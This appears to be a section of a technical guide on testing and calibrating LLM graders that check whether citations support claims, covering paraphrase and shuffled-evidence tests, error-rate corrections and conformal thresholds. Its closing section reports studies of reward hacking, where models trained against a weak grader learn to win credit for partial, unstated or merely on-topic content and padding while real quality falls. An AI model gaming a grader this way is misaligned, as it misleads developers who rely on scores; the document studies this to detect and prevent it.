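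Checks by a program can't replace an independent review of whether paraphrases keep the same meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first version of *JudgeSense* partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made a consistent judge appear inconsistent. Their program now checks that paired instructions allow the same answers and don't reverse the question. But no independent person or model has confirmed that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgment.

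### Corrections, harmless edits and padding

Correcting an error should raise a grader's score, while merely rephrasing a sentence should barely change it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this on six programs that compare a summary with its source. One generated questions about the text, one used an entailment model, three used models trained specially for the task, and one was GPT-4o-mini with a scoring prompt. They first posted the paper in November 2024, so these models are now old.

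They first sorted summaries into easy and hard cases. A small neural network learned to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the relative length of the two texts. A summary was easy if the network confidently predicted the right label, and hard if the network confidently predicted the wrong one. All six programs did best on the easy cases and worse on the hard ones, with especially sharp drops for the two older methods.

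The drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that the programs relied partly on surface features. If a human annotator mislabels a summary, the network's prediction will often look wrong, and the summary will land in the hard group. Even a perfect grader would then be marked wrong on it. The hard group may also contain more cases that are difficult for reasons unrelated to wording. Relabelling the hard cases would show how much of the drop remains after label errors are corrected.

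In the next experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inaccurate and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They compared the effect of these corrections with the effect of edits that shouldn't matter, such as using synonyms, reordering sentences or simplifying the language. A GPT-4 model made the harmless edits, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand.

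The question-based program barely responded to the corrections. Two of the specially trained models often lowered their scores when a sentence expressed the same meaning with a negation. Most programs also raised an inaccurate summary's score after someone added an irrelevant sentence copied from the source, often by at least as much as when the error was corrected. GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable at rewarding corrections and ignoring harmless edits.

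The effect of added sentences depends partly on how a score combines claims. If one of two sentences is supported, the average is 0.50. Adding another supported sentence raises it to 0.67, although the unsupported sentence is still there. Grading each claim separately avoids this problem.

Sentences with no factual content also raised the scores, which averaging doesn't explain. For the entailment model and the specially trained graders, this padding added about 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly as much as a genuine correction. In one hand-picked example, the score of a claim about a games console's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. A developer who trains a report-writing model to score well with one of the other graders could get reports with more padding and no better evidence.

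Information from GPT-4o-mini's training could influence its verdicts. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it accurate Wikipedia-based texts and versions altered to state something false. For each text, it scored one claim that matched the text and one that didn't. With accurate texts, it gave the unsupported claim the higher score in 0.2% of cases. With altered texts, where the unsupported claim was actually true, this rose to about 3%.

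That is still a small share, but the test required only that the supported claim score higher. The gap between the two scores also narrowed, which could cause more errors in a grader that passes everything above a threshold. The same situation occurs in real reports, where a true claim may cite a source that doesn't support it.

### A high rejection rate can be misleading

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial editing directly to citations. Their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, released in July 2026, is one long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, with 624 claim-citation pairs. They edited about 60% of the claims in one or more of 19 ways, including wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggerations and outdated information. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook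 that defines it as infinite.

Six language models labelled every pair. A human reviewer then checked all the labels and settled the 115 support verdicts on which the models disagreed. The reviewer could see the models' answers, so the labels aren't fully independent of them. Leung and colleagues then tested eight judges, two of which had also helped with the labelling.

The judges were good at rejecting edited claims, catching about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, such as a wrong attribution or a partial truth, and nearly 100% of those with a negation. They were much worse at accepting good citations. Depending on the judge, they wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the claims whose gold label was "supported".

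The gold labels reveal a further problem. Only 18.4% of the pairs pass on support, which is about 115. If 40% of the claims were left clean and the same share holds for the pairs, there should be about 250 clean ones. So at least 135 clean pairs must have failed, even if no edited claim passed. (One passage in the paper says that most claims were left clean, which would make the number larger.)

"Clean" here means only that nobody edited the claim. A language model wrote the original text, and some of its claims may never have had support. The pipeline could also have paired a claim with the wrong citation or supplied too little of the cited page. Many edited claims would probably have failed even before the edit, so a judge could reject one without noticing the wrong date or reversed cause that the edit introduced.

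A grader that rejected everything would catch 100% of the edits in this benchmark and agree with 82% of the gold labels. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell good citations from bad ones. The published scores and error rates are enough to reconstruct both kinds of error for two of the judges:

| Judge | F1 | Supported pairs wrongly rejected (of 115) | Unsupported pairs wrongly accepted (of 509) |
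|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | About 21 | About 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | About 54 | About 12 |
| A grader that rejects everything | 0 | 115 | 0 |

The two judges have nearly the same F1 but make opposite kinds of error. GPT-5.4-mini accepted over three times as many bad citations as it rejected good ones, so Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the main failure is excessive strictness is true only of GPT-OSS-120B. Their analysis by type of edit covers only edited claims, so it leaves out unedited claims that had no support but passed anyway.

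A better test would begin with pairs that pass the gold standard and that the judge accepts. The developer would then edit each claim and count how many verdicts change to "fail". If the judge accepted line A and then rejected line C, the change from lead to nitrate would almost certainly be the reason. The developer would learn little from the verdict on line C if the judge had rejected line A.

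### Keeping the claim and changing the page

A test can also leave the claim alone and change the evidence. Verma did this with about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs. Each test showed a model a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited case or page, and asked whether the citation supported the passage. There were three kinds of altered citation:

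- Easy: the citation leads to an unrelated case.
- Medium: it leads to another case that the same document cites.
- Hard: it leads to the right case but the wrong page.

The briefs didn't include enough of the surrounding text to make the medium version. These are the results on court opinions for 5 of the 14 model configurations:

| Model | Valid citations wrongly flagged | Easy errors caught | Medium errors caught | Hard errors caught |
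|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 13.1% | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.0% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7% | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

None of the five models caught much more than 60% of the wrong pages, although a test with only easy errors would make them all look almost perfect. GPT-4o caught the most, but it also flagged about a third of the valid citations, so its lead partly reflects a tendency to flag citations whether or not they are valid. The models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the hard errors. Some of the altered citations may still have been valid by chance, but the analysts' agreement with the intended labels suggests this explains only a small part of the misses.

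In one hard example, a court had quoted "statements must be analyzed in context" from an earlier judgment, and the test changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly made the point about context. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page included a statement that wasn't there.

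Most of the hard examples contained a direct quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were absent from the cited page. A verbatim check of that page could have caught most of these errors with very little compute. This is a strong reason to run one before the LLM judge, even though such a check misses other errors.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 36.5% of the hard errors to 51.5%, while its false flag rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. GPT-4o-mini went from 59.5% to 82.6%, but its false flag rate rose from 43.7% to 64.2%.

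The prompt appears to have made most of the models more selective as well as more skeptical, although Verma concludes that it only made them more skeptical. On court opinions, the share of hard errors caught rose by more than the share of valid citations flagged for 13 of the 14 configurations, and on briefs it did so for 11. The comparison is rough, because false flags are counted across all valid citations, while hard errors include only citations with a page number.

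### Judges that fill in missing steps

Zhao and colleagues tested how judges respond to flaws in the argument of a whole report. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make two kinds of altered version from 300 reports. One kind had a specific defect, such as a missing link between evidence and conclusion. The other kept the content but changed the presentation, for example by adding words or headings, or by relabelling existing statements as evidence. Each judge then compared the original with the altered version.

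Judges differed widely in how often they missed the defects, and DeepSeek-V3 missed the most. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had particular trouble detecting missing steps in an argument. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models tend to supply the missing step themselves and then treat the argument as complete. A judge might do the same with line D, inferring that water is safe because lead is the contaminant people worry about most. Of the presentation changes, making a report longer without adding information swayed the judges most consistently.

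The two failure rates are not comparable because they treat ties differently. A tie, where the judge rates the two versions equal, counts as a failure when the altered version has a defect and as a success when only the presentation differs. A judge that always declared a tie would miss every defect but appear unaffected by padding.

### When the average stays the same

A grader's average accuracy may barely change when the text it grades is reworded. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found this in a related task, where a judge reads the log of an AI agent's run and must identify the step that caused a failure. They had a model paraphrase the agent's reasoning at the faulty step and, as a control, at the step before it. People reviewed 60 of the rewrites and judged 56 equivalent to the original and 4 slightly different.

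Over 285 runs, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to +4.9) and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4. Paraphrasing the control step lowered each judge's accuracy by less than 2 points. Both judges therefore seem to have been about equally accurate with either wording.

However, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. GPT-4.1's gain of 1.4 points is a net gain of 4 answers, which could be 4 improvements and no losses, or 15 improvements and 11 losses. The interval's width is closer to what the second case would produce, if the runs were independent. Someone who relies on the verdict for a particular citation needs to know how many answers changed, so developers should report the number of changes in each direction as well as the average.

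Xu and Gao also fine-tuned small models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored between 99.7% and 100%, and rewording the faulty step didn't lower accuracy for the two models tested that way. But the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors artificially, and in 310 of 311 runs the log contained no reasoning after the faulty step. A model could therefore get almost every answer right by picking the last step that contained any reasoning.

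When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't been fine-tuned this way, lost 4 and 9 points. A paraphrase test couldn't have revealed the shortcut, because rewording the faulty step doesn't change where the reasoning ends.

Adversarial claims can carry similar clues. If a model writes all the false claims and people write all the true ones, a grader trained on them may learn to recognise the model's style. One precaution is to train a simple classifier on the claims without the evidence. If it can identify the false claims, the claims contain such clues. In another set of agent logs, Xu and Gao found that a classifier using the words of each step did better on inserted errors than one using only the step's structure (64% against 45%), but slightly worse on errors that agents had made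 themselves (58% against 63%).

### Shuffled evidence

Paraphrase tests mostly keep the evidence and change the claim, but a developer can also keep the claims and shuffle the evidence, so that each claim is paired with evidence that belongs to another, and then run the grader again. The grader should now fail nearly every claim. If many still pass, it is probably judging whether the claims sound true instead of checking them against the evidence.

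Suppose a grader passes 170 of 200 supported claims when given the right evidence, and 12 when the evidence is shuffled among the claims. Human reviewers find that the new evidence happens to support 4 of those 12. The other 8, or 4% of all the claims, passed without support. Running the grader again without evidence would help show whether it passed those 8 because of its own knowledge or because the claims resembled the wrong sources.

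Random shuffling is an easy test, much like Verma's unrelated cases. Even a grader that only counts shared words would pass it, since a claim about lead filters shares few words with a page about penguins. A harder shuffle pairs a claim with evidence on the same topic, such as line A with a study of a rival filter that removed 60% of lead. The hardest pairs the claim with another passage from the same source. For example, a grader should reject line A when it is paired only with the filter study's sentence about nitrate, regardless of any background knowledge the grader has about filters.

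Shuffling and paraphrasing detect different faults. A grader that ignores the evidence may do very well on faithful rewordings, because they sound as plausible as the originals. A grader that counts shared words will do well on random shuffles but still accept line C. The altered encyclopedia texts that Ramprasad and Wallace used add a third kind of test, because they contradict what the model learned in training.

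### What these tests miss

If people have checked the labels and the developer has measured the noise, these tests can show whether a grader depends too much on wording and which small changes it overlooks. But they start with a claim already paired with a fixed piece of evidence, so they can't detect faults that arose before the pairing.

The test can miss omitted context, for example. If the evidence is a snippet that stops before "in laboratory conditions", every version of the test lacks those words, and a person who labels the pair from the snippet won't know that anything is missing. A grader could therefore get a perfect score and still accept misleading quotations.

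Rewording a claim also won't expose selective citation, because it doesn't bring up the studies that the report left out. Nor does it show whether a source's findings are false, since a study can support line A even if its lead meter was faulty.

Tests with adversarial paraphrases usually run on saved text, so they skip the step where a program downloads the page. A grader may do well on a clean copy of a study but receive only the first 5,000 characters, or a cookie notice, when it checks a real report. Finding these errors requires testing the whole pipeline, including with pages that load badly or not at all.

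Finally, a test covers only the failures its writers thought to include. Leung and colleagues' list of 19 edits is longer than most, but it has no category for a changed denominator. Similarly, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that each defect in their own benchmark had survived every check that wasn't designed to find it. Developers can add a new type of edit whenever they learn of a missed failure, but someone has to keep reading real reports to find these failures.

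## From test scores to error rates on new reports

A developer who has tested a grader on labelled claims usually wants to run it on unlabelled reports. If the grader flags 10% of the citations in a new batch, the share that are actually unsupported could be much lower or higher. This is because every grader flags some good citations and misses some bad ones, and its error rates on the new reports may differ from those in the test.

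### One set of citations, several rates

In their July 2026 study, Goo and colleagues measured how far the answer depends on the grader. Four open models with 26 to 35 billion parameters answered research questions, either in bare form or with the prompts of two literature-search agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five graders then checked the citations. On 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, the same graders had these scores:

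| Grader | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to judge citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own citation checker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

On the new answers, the measured rate of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with AttrScore to about 18% with DeBERTa. The 3% is for the bare models, and the two agents' rates were a few points higher with every grader, so part of the range may come from differences between the answers rather than between the graders.

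Three graders checked the same 300 citations from the deployed pipelines. The published agreement statistics imply that AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. Truncation can't explain the difference, because all three had the full cited passage.

| Pair of graders | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on "supported" | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
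| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both graders, so the first pair scores 10/33. Goo and colleagues conclude that graders agree on what is supported but not on what to flag.

The high agreement on "supported" is weak evidence that the graders judge citations alike. Two graders that flagged 13 and 20 citations at random would still score about 0.94, because both pass nearly everything. Agreement on flags is low for two reasons. AttrScore and DeBERTa differ mainly in strictness. DeBERTa flags four times as many citations, which limits their agreement to 0.39 at most, and its flags include 9 of AttrScore's 13. AttrScore and GPT-4o flag different citations. They flag similar numbers and could have reached 0.79, but they share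 only 5 flags. Nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so it is unknown which grader was right.

The three had ROC-AUC scores of 0.87 to 0.90 on SciFact, with overlapping confidence intervals, so none is clearly the best at telling good citations from bad. A small model that runs on one local machine did as well as GPT-4o when both were set to catch the same share of bad citations.

### From the measured rate to the true one

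Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported citations and $r$ the share that the grader flags. The flags consist of the unsupported citations it catches and the supported ones it wrongly rejects:

$$r = u \times \text{specificity} + (1-u)(1-\text{recall}).$$

The invented record of 100 claims in the first section had a recall of 0.90, a specificity of 0.50 and 20 unsupported claims. The formula gives 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18, which matches the 18 claims that the grader failed. Solving for $u$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

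$$u = \frac{r-(1-\text{recall})}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

If the same grader flags 30% of a new batch, the estimated share of unsupported citations is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.40, or 50%. A pass is weaker evidence of support when more citations are unsupported. In the original 100 claims, 88% of those that passed were supported, compared with 64% in the new batch.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the new sample. If the new batch has 1,000 citations, the interval for the share that are unsupported runs from about 24% to 81%. It is wide mostly because the test set had only 20 unsupported claims from which to estimate specificity, so grading another 10,000 citations would barely narrow it.

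The correction isn't always the best use of human labels. Lee and colleagues compared it with having people label a random sample of the new material. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can be more precise for the same number of labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise.

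A low flag rate isn't reassuring either if the grader has low specificity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that when a judge misses most defects, a flag rate near zero tells you little about how many there are.

### When the correction gives an impossible answer

With DeBERTa's SciFact scores, the formula becomes

$$r = 0.97u + 0.75(1-u) = 0.75 + 0.22u.$$

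DeBERTa should therefore flag at least 75% of any set of citations, even if all of them are supported. It flagged 18% of the sample of 300, for which the correction gives an unsupported share of about −260%.

| Grader | Lowest flag rate its SciFact recall allows | Flag rate on the 300 citations |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 7% |
| DeBERTa | 75% | 18% |

AttrScore's gap could be partly chance. On a second, larger SciFact sample its recall was 0.94, which lowers the minimum to 6%. The other two gaps are far too large to be chance. If 90% of the 300 citations were supported, DeBERTa must have passed at least 80% of the supported ones, compared with 25% on SciFact. Its recall could have stayed at 25% only if more than three-quarters of the citations were unsupported and it passed nearly all of those, but then its specificity would not match its SciFact result. The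 SciFact error rates therefore don't carry over to these answers.

A likely reason is the difference in wording. A model that writes a sentence with the passage in its input tends to keep the passage's terms, so its supported claims may look more like line A than line B. SciFact's claims come from sentences in which one paper cites another, and the evidence is the cited paper's abstract, which may word the finding quite differently.

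This also weakens part of Goo and colleagues' analysis. They attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to false rejections, citing DeBERTa's recall of 0.25. That figure is plainly wrong for these citations, so it can't support their explanation, though false rejections may well be the main cause.

The impossible estimate is a useful warning, but some common practices, such as setting negative estimates to zero, would hide it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it uses the same correction to estimate how often pairs of review comments are similar. That is sensible when the true rate is tiny and chance has pushed the estimate slightly below zero. Here it would turn −260% into zero, which would wrongly reassure readers that no citations are unsupported.

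### Why the same grader errs at different rates

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new material has a different share of bad items, provided that the grader's error rates on good items and on bad items are the same as in the test. This condition was almost certain to hold in their Chatbot Arena test, because they split one collection at random into calibration and test sets. It is much less certain to hold when a developer applies error rates from a public benchmark to a new agent's reports.

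*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the condition fails. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

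This happened because Mistral Large was much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Recall plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A small denominator also magnifies every other error. With DeBERTa's SciFact value of 0.22, a change of one point in the flag rate moves the estimate by four or five points. Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and this sum separately for each model under comparison, with confidence intervals. The same problem could easily arise with citations if one agent mostly copies its sources and another rewords them, since many graders reject reworded claims more often.

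The solution is to measure the grader's error rates on the kind of reports where they will be used. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns against convenience samples, because hard items may be more common in the real data, and recommends drawing the validation items by the same random procedure as the data. For citations, that means having people label a random sample from the new reports, including citations that the grader passed. The same sample also gives an estimate of the share of unsupported citations that doesn't depend on the grader. If people find 20 unsupported citations among 200, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%.

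### A threshold that promises a catch rate

Even without knowing how many citations are unsupported, a developer may want to promise that the grader will flag most of those that are. Goo and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. The grader gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim. The procedure has four steps:

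1. Collect $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported, and have the grader score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a target catch rate $1-\alpha$ and compute $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\tau$, and flag every new citation that scores $\tau$ or less.

With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, $k$ is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24. The threshold is the 24th smallest score, so at most one of the 25 citations scores above it.

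To see why this works, imagine adding a new unsupported citation to the list. If it comes from the same kind of material as the other 25, it is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the order. The grader flags it if it takes one of the first 24, which has a probability of

$$\frac{24}{26}\approx 92.3\%.$$

Using the 23rd score as the threshold would give 23/26, or 88.5%, which is below the 90% target. In simulations with 25 examples, the conformal threshold caught 92.2% of unsupported citations, while a plain 90% cut-off on the same scores caught 84.8%. With 200 examples, the two methods caught almost the same percentage.

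The 92.3% is an average over all the sets of 25 examples that the developer might have drawn. If no two scores are tied, about 27% of those sets give a threshold so low that it catches less than 90%, and about 3% give one that catches less than 80%. With only 25 examples, the developer also can't guarantee a 98% target without flagging everything, because the threshold would have to be the 26th smallest score, which doesn't exist.

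The guarantee covers only the share of bad citations that the grader flags, not how many good ones it will also flag or how many bad ones will remain. If 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, a 90% catch rate leaves 5 of them in the report on average, but if 500 are unsupported, it leaves 50.

### Easy examples and hard ones

The proof depends on new unsupported citations resembling the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold with QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, each with supporting passages labelled by people. They used other passages from the same paper as unsupported examples. AttrScore gave these an average score of only 0.20, so they were easy to reject, and a threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them.

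They then applied the same threshold to 71 SciFact claims paired with passages that refute them. These passages are on topic, as in line C and the filter study, and their average score was 0.50. The threshold caught 37% of them (95% interval 26% to 48%). Even a threshold set to catch 98% of the easy examples caught only 61% of the hard ones.

Setting the threshold on the hard examples instead restores the 90% catch rate but raises $\tau$ to 0.83, which is also AttrScore's average score for supported SciFact claims. The grader would therefore flag many good citations along with the bad ones. On the new answers, it would flag about 46% of citations for checking, up from 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2 at the original threshold.

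Goo and colleagues describe the refuted claims as close to the hardest case and expect real errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty. That is plausible, but without labels from the deployed systems nobody knows where they fall, so neither estimate of review workload applies to a real system yet.

Their recipe for recalibration is to label at least 200 *flagged* citations from the target system. This sample leaves out the unsupported citations that the grader has already passed, which are the ones with high scores, so the new threshold would again be too low, for much the same reason as before. A random sample avoids this but requires more labelling. In their simulations, the 200 are all citations known to be unsupported, so if 10% of citations are unsupported, a developer would have to label about 2,000 random ones to find that many.

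### Replacing the source

Before sending a flagged citation to a person, the system looks for a better source among the other passages that the model received. It ranks them with BM25 and checks the top one with AttrScore. On 1,375 QASA questions, BM25 put the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice and 76% for Gemma 4 26B, the best of the language models.

BM25 often fails when the answer and the right passage use different words. On the half of the questions where the two had the most words in common, BM25 and Gemma both succeeded 89% of the time. On the quarter with the least overlap, BM25's success rate fell to 30% and Gemma's to 53%.

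BM25 can't also judge whether a passage supports a claim, because SciFact's supporting and refuting passages overlap almost equally with the claim (average Jaccard scores of 0.064 and 0.055). AttrScore separates them, with average scores of 0.83 and 0.50, but its specificity is 0.54, so it would still approve nearly half of the bad replacements if they were as hard to judge as SciFact's.

In practice, repairing citations saves little review work, because most of the claims that deserved a flag weren't supported by any passage the model had received. Even a successful repair changes only the citation, so the new one may be correct but unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, meaning that the passage supports the claim but the model didn't rely on it to write the claim.

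### When the gold labels are wrong

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested that assumption by having PhD-level specialists check claims in research reports on their own subjects. The researchers already knew the answers for 143 of the claims, including 120 real sentences with a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these 143 right.

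Most of the hidden claims were false, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly, so they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got right. They had a strong incentive to be careful, because their full pay depended on passing these hidden tests.

They then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI checkers in turn, each stronger than the last, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected 32 answers after reading a correct verdict from the checker. When they were right and the checker was wrong, they kept their answer 19 times and changed it 4 times. On the 16 claims that both got wrong, reading the checker's reasons never helped. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again.

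The 60.8% doesn't apply directly to citation labels. The specialists had to compare each claim with the scientific literature as a whole, which can take hours, while a support label requires reading only the cited source. But benchmarks for that easier task also contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues' checker disagreed with SciFact on 29 of 188 claims. After they checked these against SciFact's own evidence, the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%, so they attributed about 19 of the disagreements to errors in the benchmark. Because they reviewed only disagreements, the review could raise the checker's score but not lower it, and any claim that the checker and the label both got wrong still counted as correct.

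Label errors do the most damage when unsupported citations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are really unsupported and that annotators mislabel 5% of each kind. They correctly mark about 48 of the bad citations as unsupported, but also mark about 48 of the 950 good ones that way. Half of the "unsupported" gold labels are then wrong, so a perfect grader would appear to have a specificity of 50%. The same errors would distort a conformal threshold, because good citations with high scores would enter the list of bad examples and push $\tau$ up. Rechecking every citation labelled unsupported would remove most of this problem, and in this example that means re-reading fewer than 100 citations.

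### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers can also use a grader to train the model that writes the reports. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model then produces more of whatever the grader accepts, including answers the grader should have rejected.

A simple reward scheme shows how each type of error matters. The model gets +1 for a citation that passes, −1 for one that fails and 0 for a claim without a citation. With two of the graders' SciFact scores, purely as an illustration, the average rewards are:

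| Grader | Supported claim with citation | Unsupported claim with citation | Claim without citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | +0.80 | −0.08 | 0 |
| DeBERTa | −0.50 | −0.94 | 0 |

With DeBERTa, even good citations lose points on average, so the model can score best by not citing at all. It could also learn to copy its sources word for word, since line A would pass more often than line B. With AttrScore, bad citations lose almost no points on average, and any type that passes more than half the time gains points. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini, which made opposite kinds of error in Leung and colleagues' citation benchmark, would probably also train a model to behave in different ways.

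This is reasoning from the scheme, and the best related experiment didn't involve citations. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as facts that it should mention. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit, and counted how many of these credits a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected:

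| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The developer would have seen only the rising score. The panel can be wrong, and each set-up was trained only once, but the pattern also appeared with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

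The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size, each with a close parallel in citation checking. In the first, the grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, as it might for a sentence about lead and nitrate when the source covers only lead. In the second, it filled in something the answer left unstated, as a lenient judge might for line D. In the third, it accepted an answer because the topic matched. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

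The stronger grader didn't solve every problem in the medical run. Judges with the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but without the list, the same judges preferred the original model's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the reward was for including content, and very little was for avoiding errors. A reward based on citation support could have a similar gap, because a model could raise its score with many safe, trivial claims, or leave out the nitrate result, without any false acceptances.

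A developer can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge a known bias to see when a model starts to exploit it and test whether a detector identifies the exploitation.

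Training also makes the earlier calibration unreliable. The error rates and the conformal threshold both come from citations written before the model learned what the grader accepts. After training, its unsupported citations are likely to be the ones that score highest, so the threshold will catch fewer of them than it was set to catch. The developer then has to label a new random sample from the trained model's reports and reset the threshold.
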